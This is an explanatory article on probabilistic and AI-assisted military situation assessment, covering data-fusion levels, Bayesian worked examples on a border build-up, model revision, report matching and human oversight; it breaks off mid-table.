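# AI-assisted military situation assessment: building, revising, testing and overseeing the models

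## What military situation assessment is and where models enter it

Military situation assessment is the judgement of which forces are present in an area, how they relate to one another, what they are doing and what they are likely to do next. Intelligence analysts and operations staffs make this judgement to help a commander plan. For most of history they worked from maps and written reports. Many now also use decision-support systems, software that gives people assessments, rankings or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Developers now train much of it on data.

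Situation assessment is hard because nobody observes a situation directly. Sensors pick up emissions, shapes and fragments of conversation. Analysts infer the rest, often in a hurry and often about people who want to mislead them.

### One radar, several explanations

*Network Fragments* (Laskey and Mahoney, 1997), a paper on building probability models for situation assessment, describes an analyst with three reports. The newest is of an emission from a Straight Flush, a radar used with the SA-6 surface-to-air missile, and it includes an error ellipse, the area on the map where the radar may be. An earlier image shows a unit of unknown type inside that ellipse. The third report, from several hours ago, is of another Straight Flush emission, and its ellipse hardly overlaps the new one.

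The analyst is trying to work out how many missile batteries there are. The radar in the new report may belong to the unit in the image. It may also belong to the battery behind the older radar report, but the analyst considers this possible but unlikely, because the two ellipses should overlap more if that battery had stayed put. The battery could have moved between the reports. The radar could also belong to another battery that no sensor has picked up before.

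Whether there are two batteries or one that moved affects more than the count. Batteries form regiments, and a regiment typically spaces its batteries so that their coverage overlaps a little but together they cover as much airspace as possible. Two batteries at a suitable distance may therefore belong to one regiment, and the analyst then has to work out what that regiment is there to defend. A single battery that drove down the road provides much less basis for this reasoning.

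To choose between these explanations, she uses the three reports along with the other side's doctrine, what its equipment can and cannot do, terrain, weather, communications traffic and human informants. When the next report arrives, she has to account for that too.

### Levels of fusion, and what the analyst has in mind

Engineers call combining such reports data fusion. The usual scheme for dividing up the work came from a US government committee, the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), in the late 1980s. In *Evolution of the JDL Model*, Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023) define data fusion as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be anything from a signal to a whole scenario. Their current version of the scheme has five levels, which the radar case illustrates.

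| Level | What people or software estimate | In the radar case |
|---|---|---|
| 0: signals and features | Patterns in raw measurements | The pulses match a Straight Flush |
| 1: individual objects | Identity, position, movement | An SA-6 battery's radar is somewhere in the ellipse |
| 2: situation | Relations among objects, and what they form together | The battery belongs to a regiment that defends a particular area |
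| 3: impact | Courses of action and outcomes | How long the battery will stay, and what that means for one's own plans |
| 4: the system itself | The accuracy and alignment of one's own sensors and models | Whether the error ellipses are as large as they should be |

Level 2 is situation assessment in the narrow, technical sense. It is difficult because it involves relations, which sensors mostly cannot detect. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006) gives the example that knowing someone is healthy, wealthy and wise does not reveal whom that person is married to. Likewise, a perfect list of vehicles does not show who commands whom. Analysts can also use known relations to infer the presence of undetected objects. An analyst who finds a fire-control radar and knows what a missile battery consists of has reason to expect launchers nearby, even if no sensor has found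 them.

Threat belongs to Level 3, and Steinberg, following earlier work, treats it as a product of capability, opportunity and intent. Troops and fuel near a border are fairly good evidence of the capability and opportunity to attack, but much weaker evidence of intent, since an army that wants to frighten its neighbour moves the same troops and fuel. An enemy radar reveals its type and position whenever it transmits, generally with no attempt to deceive. But the enemy may also use decoys and deceptive jamming, so Steinberg wants a fusion system to estimate the reliability of every source along with the situation.

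Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues warn that processing need not follow the order of the numbered levels, though the word "levels" suggests a sequence, and that people can perform any of the functions. Llinas, Bowman and colleagues (2004), in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, note that staff can project impact directly from a single object, without first building a Level 2 picture. They also point out that a mechanised brigade is one object for some purposes and a situation with internal structure for others.

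The JDL scheme describes products, which may go unread. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley used the term situation awareness for the state of knowledge in a person's head. It consists of perceiving the elements in the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Perception corresponds roughly to fusion Levels 0 and 1, comprehension to Level 2, and projection to Level 3. Endsley's model is also a loop in which comprehension drives the search for new data and the new data feed comprehension, as *A comprehensive model and computational methods to improve Situation Awareness* (2021) describes. An officer can look at an excellent Level 2 estimate and take in only the icons, so anyone who judges the quality of an assessment has to consider both the estimate and what the officer understood from it.

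### Which model does which work

An image classifier works mostly at Levels 0 and 1. It converts pixels into scores for a set of categories, such as tank, truck or launcher. The rest of the process uses those scores as one more report. A high score for "launcher" is some evidence that a launcher is there, but how much depends on how often the classifier gives such scores to things that are not launchers.

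A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities whose arrows and probability tables show how they depend on each other. It suits Levels 2 and 3, where someone has to weigh reports of different kinds against rival explanations. In the simplest use, experts fix the network once and staff enter the evidence from each new case. Laskey and Mahoney give medical diagnosis as the typical example, because the same variables apply to every patient. For their radar analyst, the number of units and the relevant variables change from one situation to the next. A radar's emission mode, for example, is a key clue to what a missile battery is doing, but it has no meaning for a unit without a radar. The software therefore has to assemble a network to fit each situation.

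Language models work on text and can summarise reports, draft briefings and find passages in long documents. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a modest use. Image analysts have to compare what they see with technical manuals that may run to hundreds of pages. The language model retrieves the relevant passages and explains the rules, and the analyst decides. A language model can also write "an attack is unlikely" in a fluent paragraph, but a reviewer has no table of probabilities to check that statement against unless it is based on a separate calculation.

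These divisions are loose. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues object to reserving numerical methods for the low levels and symbolic methods for the high ones, and they note that machine learning may infer a situation directly from measurements. That could be faster and perhaps more accurate, but it leaves out the intermediate results, such as the identification of a particular radar or battery, where a human checker could have caught a mistake.

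Real systems combine all of these methods. Wood and colleagues, relying on the company's own description, report that Palantir's MetaConstellation uses vision models to track vehicles, language processing to parse text feeds, and user-defined rules to trigger notifications. Each part can fail in its own ways, so asking whether "the AI" in such a product is accurate is a badly posed question.

### Bayes' rule

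Bayes' rule is the standard method for weighing a report against rival explanations. In an invented example, an army has been gathering troops near a neighbour's border. The neighbour's intelligence staff works with three hypotheses, which are rival explanations to which a model gives probabilities. Before the latest report, the staff gives 60% to a large exercise, 30% to pressure to win a concession and 10% to preparation for an attack.

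Those figures are the priors. A sensible prior starts from the base rate, which is how often the event occurs, regardless of the latest report. If one in ten comparable past build-ups led to an attack, 10% is a reasonable starting point.

Now an image shows a field hospital going up behind the troops. For each hypothesis the staff needs a likelihood: the probability of seeing this report if that hypothesis is true. It settles on 20% for an exercise, 30% for pressure and 90% for an attack. In words, Bayes' rule tells the staff to multiply each prior by its likelihood, and then to divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 100%. As a formula:

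P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, in this case a report. P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the likelihood, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the staff has taken the report into account. P(E) is the probability of seeing the report at all, which is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the report | Product | Posterior |
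|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 60% | 20% | 0.12 | 40% |
| Pressure | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 30% |
| Attack | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 30% |
| Sum | 100% | | 0.30 | 100% |

The probability of an attack has tripled, but an exercise is still the most likely explanation. The probability of pressure has not changed, because the report was exactly as probable under that hypothesis as it was overall.

The 90% is the chance of a field hospital given an attack. The common mistake is to read it as the chance of an attack given a field hospital, which is 30%. The two figures differ because attacks are rare and hospitals often appear for other reasons. A briefer who tells a commander that the hospital is "90% consistent with an attack" has said something true, but has probably left the commander thinking an attack is three times as likely as it is.

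Readers are likely to dispute the inputs to this calculation, not the arithmetic. They may ask who judged that only 20% of exercises would produce such a report, and how many exercises that judgment was based on.

### New evidence, a new model, a new decision

Suppose a report raises the probability of an attack from 10% to 30%, while the priors and likelihoods that the staff wrote down stay the same. The model is working normally, even if its figures change sharply throughout the day.

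Suppose next that a liaison officer says this army has recently started taking field hospitals on most of its exercises. The staff raises the likelihood under "exercise" from 20% to 70% and runs the same calculation on the same image. The result is now 70% for exercise and 15% each for pressure and attack. The assessment changed because the staff revised the model, even though nothing had happened at the border. A model revision is any change to a fielded model's parameters, structure, components or data sources.

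A commander who saw a 30% probability of a hospital yesterday and sees 15% today cannot tell from the number whether new evidence has made a hospital less likely or somebody has edited a likelihood in the model. If there is new evidence, a reviewer examines the report and its source. If a likelihood was edited, a reviewer has to check whether the new value is better than the old one and how it affects every other assessment that depends on it.

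The line between changing a model's conclusions and changing the model itself is harder to see in an adaptive model, whose parameters or structure change while it is in use. Wood and colleagues list the possibility of retraining in changing environments as one attraction of machine learning for decision support. If a model retrains itself on incoming data, one image can change both today's conclusion and the weight the model will give an identical image tomorrow.

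A commander's decision can change while the assessment stays the same. At 30%, the commander might put a reserve brigade on shorter notice, then stand it down a day later because another sector needs the transport, even though the assessment is still 30%. The probability can also double and the commander sensibly do nothing, because the brigade is already where it should be. After a bad outcome, people tend to describe all these cases as "the assessment changed", and an inquiry that accepts the phrase will have trouble finding out what went wrong.

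### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system produces output for a person to read, whereas an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without contemporaneous human input. Wood and colleagues take the latter definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense, whose Directive 3000.09 sets its policy on such weapons. The border staff's model does not engage targets, and its errors cause harm through what people do or fail to do after reading its output.

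Wood and colleagues seem right to argue that criticisms of autonomous weapons often do not apply to decision-support systems, and vice versa. The main worries about autonomous weapons are whether they are reliable and predictable, and how often they will mistake their targets. The main worries about decision support include effects on the people who read its output, such as automation bias, which means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. A better sensor helps with the worries about weapons, but it may not reduce automation bias, and could even make it worse if people stop checking a system that is usually right.

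Decision support covers uses with very different stakes. Wood and colleagues separate the processing of intelligence from the recommendation of targets, while conceding that systems of both sorts can make exactly the same mistakes. The difference is in the consequences of using the output. One platform may serve both purposes, as the US military's Maven Smart System does. It had over 100,000 users by September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) reports that the platform's language model helps to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. The stakes also rise, even if the model stays the same, when an officer helps choose a target using an assessment that analysts made for early warning.

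Human oversight is supposed to catch such things. It means that identifiable people can check an assessment, overrule it or withdraw the model behind it, and that they have the time, information and authority to do so. If a person merely clicks "approve", the system still counts as decision support, because the person formally made the decision, but this falls short of oversight.

### The order of the work

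An overseer can go through the work in roughly the order staffs do it, except that testing comes before first use and again after every revision.

| Task | What an overseer needs to find out |
|---|---|
| State the hypotheses and build the model | Is the innocent explanation on the list, and where did each probability come from? |
| Combine the reports | Are these two reports, or one source that the staff has counted twice? |
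| Revise the model during operations | Who changed what, on what grounds, and can they undo it? |
| Test the model | Of the events to which it gave 30%, did about 30% occur? |
| Review the output | Did the analyst have a view of her own before seeing the model's? |
| Set the rules on use | Which decisions may rest on this assessment, and who gave permission? |
| Investigate an error | Can an investigator rebuild what the model put out and what people did with it, and who answers for the result? |

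## Stating the hypotheses and building the model

A probabilistic model can assign probabilities only to the hypotheses its builders included. Bayes' rule divides 100% among those hypotheses even when the true explanation is missing, so a reviewer should read the list of hypotheses before any of the numbers.

This section returns to the border build-up example and builds the model from scratch, with new figures. As troops gather, the neighbouring country's intelligence staff writes down three hypotheses: a large exercise, preparation for an attack, and a routine rotation, in which new brigades relieve the ones already there.

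### Writing the list

Bayes' rule requires a set of hypotheses that covers every possibility and in which no two can be true at once. The staff's first draft meets neither condition. Its hypotheses overlap because relieving brigades may train together before the old ones leave, and an army can use an exercise as cover for an attack. The staff can remove the overlap by defining each hypothesis by what the army's leaders intend to do with the troops over the next 30 days. If the leaders intend to send the troops across the border, the correct hypothesis is attack preparation, however much the troops train in the meantime.

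Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes how a CIA office faced the same problem in the mid-1970s, when it issued regular reports on the chance of war in the Middle East. Its four hypotheses were that nobody planned major hostilities within 30 days, that Syria planned to attack Israel, that Israel planned to attack an Arab state, and that Egypt planned to disavow its disengagement agreement. Schweitzer concedes that these might overlap and didn't cover every possibility, and recalls the elder Moltke's remark that an enemy with three courses open to him usually takes the fourth. The office still treated the four as mutually exclusive. If Syria and Israel had both been planning an attack, strong evidence of Syria's plan would have lowered the probability assigned to Israel's, because the four probabilities had to add up to 100%.

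When several hypotheses can be true together, *Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models* (Ben-Bassat, 2013) sets out a cleaner remedy, which is to make each one a separate yes-or-no question. An attacker facing three defended posts may target none, one, two or all three, so each post gets its own node in the network. This makes the model bigger, since three yes-or-no questions already allow eight combinations. The border staff keeps a single list because its 30-day definitions have removed the overlap.

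### Choosing indicators

An indicator is something observable whose probability differs from one hypothesis to another. As Edwards (1966) points out in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, an item that is equally probable under every hypothesis leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged. Tanks near the border are a poor indicator here because exercises, attacks and rotations all bring them. Field hospitals are a better one because an army that expects casualties wants them close, whereas only some exercises include them and rotations hardly ever do.

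Many pieces of evidence that seem significant turn out to be weak when an analyst compares how probable they are if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. In one of Schweitzer's examples, Israel's finance minister says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. An analyst judges this statement 99% probable if Israel is planning an offensive and 80% probable if it is not, so it raises the probability that Israel is planning one from 10% to only 12%.

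Some evidence is awkward to handle because it also influences the event in question. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gives the case of President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped to deter the shipment, so the warnings should if anything have lowered the odds of missiles. A mechanical analyst would have raised the odds, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if missiles were on their way. For such evidence, Zlotnick suggests asking instead what the odds would be after the warning if they had been even before it.

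The absence of events is also hard to account for, because reporting systems seldom record it. Schweitzer's office sometimes added an artificial item to the list and asked how probable it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would have come to light.

### Priors and likelihoods

The border staff gets its priors by counting the 40 earlier build-ups in its files. Of these, 28 were exercises, 10 were rotations and 2 came before attacks, which gives priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

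Likelihoods are harder to get. Schweitzer describes a favourable case, identifying military units in photographs, where an analyst might put the chance of seeing a group of ten tanks at 90% for a motorised rifle battalion and 10% for an infantry unit. Analysts began with informed guesses and later added a study of known units. For political intentions, they had nothing comparable to count. Instead, a coordinator at the CIA office circulated a common list of items without saying who had contributed them, and each analyst judged every item alone. The office also banned likelihoods of zero, because a single zero reduces a hypothesis's probability to zero and no later evidence can raise it.

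The border staff has two reports to assess, one that the army has moved field hospitals forward and another that it has cancelled leave.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of hospital report | After hospital report | Likelihood of leave report | After both reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Attack preparation | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Routine rotation | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

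Each hypothesis's posterior after the hospital report serves as its prior for the leave report, so the probability of attack preparation rises from 0.05 to 0.29 after the first report and to 0.46 after the second.

The prior strongly affects the result when a staff has only two reports. If a historian persuades the staff that one of the two past attacks was really an exercise that got out of hand, the prior falls to 0.025 and the final figure from 46% to 29%. If instead one of the 28 exercises was really an attack that the army called off, the final figure rises to 57%. A reviewer who has time to check only one input might well choose those 40 old cases. Edwards thought that priors hardly matter in a military system, because the mass of incoming information would outweigh them within perhaps five minutes. That may be true for a warning centre that receives a large amount of independent data.

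### What a missing hypothesis does

The staff's new list leaves out pressure to win a concession. Suppose the staff adds pressure as a fourth hypothesis with a prior of 0.10, taken from the exercise share. The staff sets its likelihoods close to those for an attack, at 0.50 for the hospitals and 0.80 for the leave.

| Hypothesis | After both reports, three hypotheses | After both reports, four hypotheses |
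|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 53% | 27% |
| Attack preparation | 46% | 27% |
| Routine rotation | 1% | 1% |
| Pressure | absent | 45% |

Without the fourth row, much of the probability that belonged to pressure had gone to attack preparation, the most similar hypothesis on the list. A missing hypothesis can also hide the danger. If the staff had listed only exercise and rotation, the same two reports would have led to a 98% probability of an exercise.

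This is hard to notice from the calculation. The chance of receiving both reports is about 5% on the three-hypothesis list and 3% on the list without attack preparation, a difference too small to raise an alarm. A low probability under every listed hypothesis is not a reliable warning either, because any sufficiently detailed report is improbable under every hypothesis.

Edwards advises leaving room in principle for an explanation that isn't on the list. But nobody can say how probable a field hospital is given "something else", so he would calculate the probabilities as if the listed hypotheses were complete, and have people ask separately whether any of them fits the facts well enough. This check is informal, and a busy staff could easily skip it.

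A hypothesis can also be lost when it is merged into a broader one. Suppose the staff combines exercise and rotation into "no attack". The probability of cancelled leave under "no attack" is 32% before the hospital report and 38% after it, because the report nearly rules out a rotation and exercises more often involve cancelled leave. An analyst's earlier estimate of this likelihood is then out of date, even though her views about exercises and rotations haven't changed.

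Zlotnick shows how much this can matter with the example of a large power that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then, the threats have made heavy pressure short of war the only believable form of "no invasion", and the troop movement is almost as probable under that hypothesis as under invasion. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the report of the movement barely changes the odds, even though it will look decisive in hindsight. Listing pressure as a separate hypothesis would not make the report more informative, but it would show the commander that only pressure and attack were still plausible.

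### Drawing the dependencies

When the staff multiplied the two likelihoods, it assumed that the reports were independent given the hypothesis. The reports may still tend to occur together. Edwards uses nearly the same example, in which a country about to start a war would probably both cancel its soldiers' leave and recall its diplomats. These events go together, but each keeps its full weight as evidence because only the coming war links them.

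Multiplying the two probabilities gives the wrong result when something else links forward hospitals and cancelled leave. Suppose one exercise in five is very large. Large exercises involve forward hospitals 42% of the time and cancelled leave 80% of the time, while for small ones the figures are 2% and 30%. The averages over all exercises are still 10% and 40%, as in the staff's table. But the chance of seeing both in one exercise is now 7.2%, not the 4% found by multiplying 10% by 40%. With that correction, the probability of attack preparation after both reports falls from 46% to 32%.

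A Bayesian network can represent this with an extra node for the size of the exercise, with an arrow to it from the hypothesis and arrows from it to both reports. Leaving out an arrow between two nodes assumes that neither directly influences the other, and experts who check the numbers in the tables can easily overlook these assumptions. The border staff checks its files again, finds no such link between hospitals and leave, and keeps its three hypotheses and its 46% estimate while it considers whether to add pressure as a fourth hypothesis.

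### People judge, the machine combines

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, found in experiments that people were too cautious when they combined evidence in their heads. In one experiment, students drew poker chips from a bag that held either 60% blue and 40% red chips or the reverse. When they had drawn 25 more blue chips than red, the probability that the bag was mostly blue was above 99.99% by Bayes' rule, but the students estimated it at 80% to 90%. Edwards therefore proposed probabilistic information processing (PIP), in which experts judge how strongly each report favours one hypothesis over another and a computer combines their judgements by Bayes' rule.

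His team first tried to estimate likelihoods directly, as the probability of each report under each hypothesis. Six experimenters tried this on 777 invented intelligence items and found that they could not do it. Irrelevant detail makes a report less probable under every hypothesis. For example, a report that the cake at a diplomatic reception had candied edelweiss on it is less probable than a report that it had candied flowers, though the type of flower has no bearing on war. The team switched to estimating likelihood ratios, such as "twice as probable under war as under peace", in which the effect of irrelevant detail cancels out.

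The main experiment was set in a fictional 1975. Edwards chose 34 students by a hard exam on that world's history and sensors, and they judged 18 scenarios of 60 items of evidence each. The items came from missile-warning radar, photographic satellites, and spies and diplomats. The six hypotheses were four specific wars, "some other major conflict", and peace. The PIP group gave five likelihood ratios per item, each comparing a war with peace. Three other groups combined the evidence in their heads and reported their running opinion as odds, as probabilities, or as a fair price for insurance against each war. Edwards meant the insurance version to resemble the practice of the time.

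The groups mostly agreed on which way the evidence pointed but differed greatly in how far it moved them. Evidence that brought the PIP group to 99:1 in favour of a war brought the odds group to 4:1, the probability group to 4.6:1 and the insurance group to 1.9:1. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968), the published version, gives 4.5:1 for the next best system.

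Edwards called PIP at least twice as efficient as its nearest rival. He meant that the same evidence moved the odds further, which is an advantage only if the odds should have moved that far. As Edwards acknowledges, nobody could know whether they should have, because the experimenters had made up the items and there was no true answer to score against. He also chose items that had little to do with one another, which suits a method that treats each item separately.

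Better evidence comes from tasks with a known answer. In *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, Kaplan and Newman (1963) showed 18 students where simulated bombs had landed and asked which of three kinds of target the enemy was aiming at. The right answer received the highest probability both when students judged the hypotheses directly and when they judged likelihoods from which a computer calculated the probabilities, but with the computer its probability rose higher and sooner. More scattered impacts hurt only the unaided judgements. Edwards reports another laboratory task in which PIP came close to the theoretical optimum, sometimes overshooting and sometimes undershooting it. He also reports that PIP did slightly worse than unaided judgement when Kaplan and Newman's group made the bombing task more complicated.

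In September 1969 the CIA tried a version of the method to estimate whether the Soviet Union would attack China within the month. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how six senior analysts began with probabilities between 20% and 85%. Each week they pooled the events that had influenced them into one list, trimmed it until the items were roughly independent, and judged how probable each event was with and without a coming attack. For five of the six, the calculated probability of an attack stayed below the analyst's own intuitive figure. No attack came, so the lower figures look better in hindsight, but this is only one case, and any method biased towards predicting peace would also have looked good.

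The more persuasive benefit was having a record of how each analyst judged the evidence. Before the trial, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, anyone could see that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant while another had taken it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

Edwards also brought back 11 of the students and let some of them see the computer's running probabilities while they judged new items. Those students' judgements moved the odds less, apparently because they were partly adjusting their ratios to reach a total they liked. Edwards concluded that the people who judge likelihoods should not see the current result, which affects how a staff should set up its screens. He expected this to be hard to enforce.

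### When one network will not do

The border staff's model is one fixed drawing, which works while the question is about the army as a whole. When the staff asks what each brigade is doing, it has the same problem as Laskey and Mahoney's radar analyst, because the number and type of units change. A fixed drawing would need a slot for every brigade that might appear.

Laskey and Mahoney store the knowledge in network fragments, which are small groups of related variables together with the probabilities that link them. In their missile-battery example, two fragments cover how good a location is, given the battery's activity and what the place offers, and a third links the battery's activity to how long it will stay. A fragment holds the probability tables for some of its variables, and the rest are inputs whose tables are in other fragments. When a case arrives, the software copies the fragments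 it needs, fills in the name of the unit and the time, and joins the copies wherever they share a variable.

Sometimes two fragments each describe a different influence on the same variable, and the software needs a rule for combining them. A common rule is the noisy-OR, which assumes that each cause has an independent chance of producing the effect. If one cause alone would produce it 60% of the time and another 50%, both together produce it 80% of the time, since the effect fails only when both causes fail (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Experts then don't have to judge every combination of causes, provided the causes do act independently.

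The software retrieves a set of fragments for each type that an unidentified unit might be. A variable such as radar mode takes the value "not applicable" if the type has no radar.

*Constructing Situation Specific Belief Networks* (Mahoney and Laskey, 2013, originally 1998) uses an artillery battalion to show how a network is assembled. A report places a moving unit, A, at a certain location. An intercept suggests that a second unit, B, is stationary and may be one of A's batteries. It is raining hard. The analyst asks whether A will still be moving later and how suitable two other locations would be for B. The software works backwards from these questions and from the reports, collecting everything that influences them. It then removes variables that lie on no path between the evidence and the questions. The result is a situation-specific network, the smallest one that can answer the analyst's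 questions.

In the example, the software removes the units' missions, among other variables, by averaging over the possible missions and including the result in the remaining tables. The small network gives the same answer as the full one, but a reviewer has to go back to the library of fragments to see that it contains an assumption about missions. Both papers describe and illustrate a method, but neither tests whether the resulting assessments are accurate. Deciding which unit a report refers to is a separate problem that is part of combining reports.

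Multi-entity Bayesian networks give the same idea a stricter form. Park and Laskey (2018), in *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness*, describe them as Bayesian networks combined with first-order logic, the formal language for statements about any number of objects. One fragment can then apply to every brigade and every hour, and the software generates an ordinary network for the brigades and hours at hand. Fragments that meet certain formal conditions are guaranteed to fit together into one consistent set of probabilities, though those probabilities can still be wrong. For example, no variable may influence itself through a loop, and each variable's table must be in exactly one fragment. Park and Laskey say that building such a model for a new application remains difficult, and they offer a set of standard parts as a starting point.

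### Letting the situation change

All the border figures so far were calculated as if the army's intention were fixed. Zlotnick warns that evidence goes out of date because governments reconsider. A Soviet assurance from the summer of 1962, for example, became weaker evidence of Soviet policy with each month that passed. A dynamic Bayesian network allows for such changes by repeating the network for each time step and specifying the probabilities of moving from one state to another between steps.

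Suppose that on any given day 2% of exercises turn into attack preparation, and leaders call off 10% of attack preparations and let the troops carry on exercising. If the staff puts the probability of attack preparation at 46% one evening, it falls to 42% by the next evening without any new reports. The fixed model would have left it at 46% indefinitely. But the staff must also justify the two daily rates, and there are fewer records of leaders changing their minds than there are of hospitals.

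Liu (2015), in *Mixture Modeling based Probabilistic Situation Awareness*, tests two simple models of this kind on a simulated object moving among three sensitive areas. In the first, a hidden Markov model, an unobserved situation (safe, potentially dangerous or dangerous) changes over time and produces noisy sensor readings. This model gave its highest probability of danger when the object touched the edge of one area, and a lower one when the object went straight through the middle of another. The second model also tracked the object's position and speed, and its probability of danger approached 100% each time the object entered an area. Liu calls this a toy case, but it shows that leaving out intermediate variables such as position and speed can distort the answer even when the model correctly represents change over time.

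### Other kinds of model

Expert-built networks have three main alternatives, and they differ in what data they need, what a reviewer can trace, and how they express doubt.

Dempster-Shafer methods let a source support a group of hypotheses without dividing the support among them. A staff that trusts a hospital report only 70% can put 0.7 on "exercise or attack" and leave the other 0.3 on the whole list of hypotheses. If a second report then puts 0.5 on attack and 0.5 on the whole list, the combined result for attack is a range from 50% (called belief) to 100% (called plausibility). The range shows ignorance in a way that a single probability cannot. But the calculation leaves out the base rate. If the staff also enters priors of 0.70 for exercise, 0.05 for attack and 0.25 for the rest of the list, the same two reports give attack only 11%. An overseer who sees a Dempster-Shafer figure should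 ask whether it includes a base rate.

Dempster's rule can also produce odd results when sources conflict. If one source assigns 99% to an exercise and 1% to a rotation, and another assigns 99% to an attack and 1% to a rotation, the rule assigns 100% to a rotation, because it is the only explanation that both sources allow. Bayes' rule does the same if the likelihoods contain the same zeros, so Schweitzer's ban on zeros is good advice for both rules.

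A trained classifier learns the link between reports and situations from labelled examples, so it needs no expert to write a table. It is usually the better choice when examples are plentiful, as with pictures of vehicles. But the border staff has only two attacks in its files, and Liu notes that the training data needed to learn models of situations are seldom available in practice. Developers can balance a small set by including as many attacks as non-attacks, but the classifier then learns a base rate of 50%. If it gives an 80% chance of attack and is otherwise sound, the correct chance for a border where 5% of build-ups precede attacks is about 17%.

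Language models need no local examples and can read reports as they arrive. They can also propose hypotheses, which Edwards's PIP system could not do. If asked what else might explain forward hospitals and cancelled leave, a current model will readily suggest coercive pressure. Its probabilities are harder to use, because the model's explanation of a figure may not describe how it reached that figure. A staff can avoid much of this problem by having the model propose hypotheses and likelihoods in a table. People then correct the table, and ordinary software multiplies the likelihoods.

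| Model | What it needs | What a reviewer can trace | How it expresses doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-built Bayesian network | Expert time, and past cases for the base rates | Every prior, likelihood and arrow | One probability per hypothesis |
| Dempster-Shafer method | Judgements of how far each source supports which group of hypotheses | Each source's contribution and the rule that combined them | A range from belief to plausibility |
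| Trained classifier | Many labelled examples that resemble the case | The training data and test results, but seldom the reason for one output | A score, which needs a calibration test before anyone reads it as a probability |
| Language model | No local examples, but a clear question and the reports | The prompt, the sources and the written answer | Words or a number, with no visible calculation unless the staff requires one |

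These differences follow from how the methods work and do not show which would be most accurate on a given build-up. But the expert-built network has a practical advantage for rare events such as attacks. With only two past cases, every method depends on somebody's judgement, and in the network a reviewer can find and dispute it.

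## Combining reports into one assessment

So far the border staff has multiplied in each report's likelihood as if it knew exactly what the report was about and where it came from, which staffs seldom know. A new report may concern a unit already on the map, or it may be an old report arriving by another route. Its source may be careless or lying, and the information may be a week old. If the staff misjudges any of this, the probability will be wrong even if every likelihood in the table is right.

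### Matching reports to units

An image shows a tank battalion near the border, and an hour later a radio intercept places a tank battalion 12 kilometres away. There may be two battalions, or one that moved or that the intercept mislocated. Suppose the staff initially thinks there is an 80% chance of one battalion and a 20% chance of two. They expect reports this far apart 5% of the time if there is one battalion and 20% of the time if there are two. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.05 and 0.2 by 0.20 gives 0.04 both times, so the two explanations are now equally likely. A map has to show either one icon or two, so it hides this uncertainty.

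*Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (Laskey, Mahoney and Wright, 2001) describes how software can keep such alternatives open inside a Bayesian network. In its example, the aim is to work out which companies are present and what they are doing from reports of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and trucks. A platoon usually has four vehicles, and a company has two or three platoons plus a headquarters platoon.

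When the first report of a platoon arrives, the software creates a hypothetical platoon and a hypothetical company containing it. The second report may concern the same platoon, another platoon of the same company, or a platoon of a different company. The software copies the relevant network fragments for each possibility and joins the copies through an extra node, whose states are the units the report might concern. A third report might concern either of the platoons already in the network or a new one.

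If both reports turn out to concern one platoon, the second platoon doesn't exist, so its type and activity are undefined. The software gives those variables the special value "\*", meaning "not relevant to the query". It uses the same value for false alarms and for a third platoon that a company has lost in combat. A hypothetical unit with a high probability of "\*" is probably not there, so the software can drop it.

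The number of ways to group reports into units grows very fast with the number of reports. Five companies have about 80 vehicles, which might produce 90 reports once false alarms are included, and there are over 2.5 million ways to pick four of those reports as the first platoon. Most are absurd because they join vehicles that are far apart. A limit on distance reduces the choice to 210 for a cluster of ten vehicles. Several hundred combinations still remain for each set of reports, so rules that Laskey and colleagues call suggestors pick out the promising ones, and only those go into the network. If the network identifies a group as, say, a mechanised infantry platoon, that can trigger further suggestors, and the cycle repeats. The staff doesn't need to know which report belongs to which tank, as long as the number, location, type and activity of the companies are about right.

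These shortcuts rely on vehicles of one platoon staying close together. Laskey and colleagues mention that headquarters vehicles routinely visit other platoons, and a unit that spreads out to avoid detection would make the assumption even less reliable. A correct combination that fails the distance test never reaches the network, so no later calculation can recover it. The version they had built was simpler than the design. For each report, it considered only one nominated match or a false alarm, so it could not have held the border staff's two explanations at 50% each. A reviewer of such a system should ask how many alternatives it keeps and which ones it discards.

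### One report that arrives twice

The border staff's hospital report came from its own imagery unit. The next morning, an ally's liaison office passes on the same report in different words, without naming the source. The staff mistakes it for a new report and again applies likelihoods of 0.10 for an exercise, 0.60 for attack preparation and 0.02 for a rotation.

| Hypothesis | Prior | After the hospital report | After counting the relayed copy as new |
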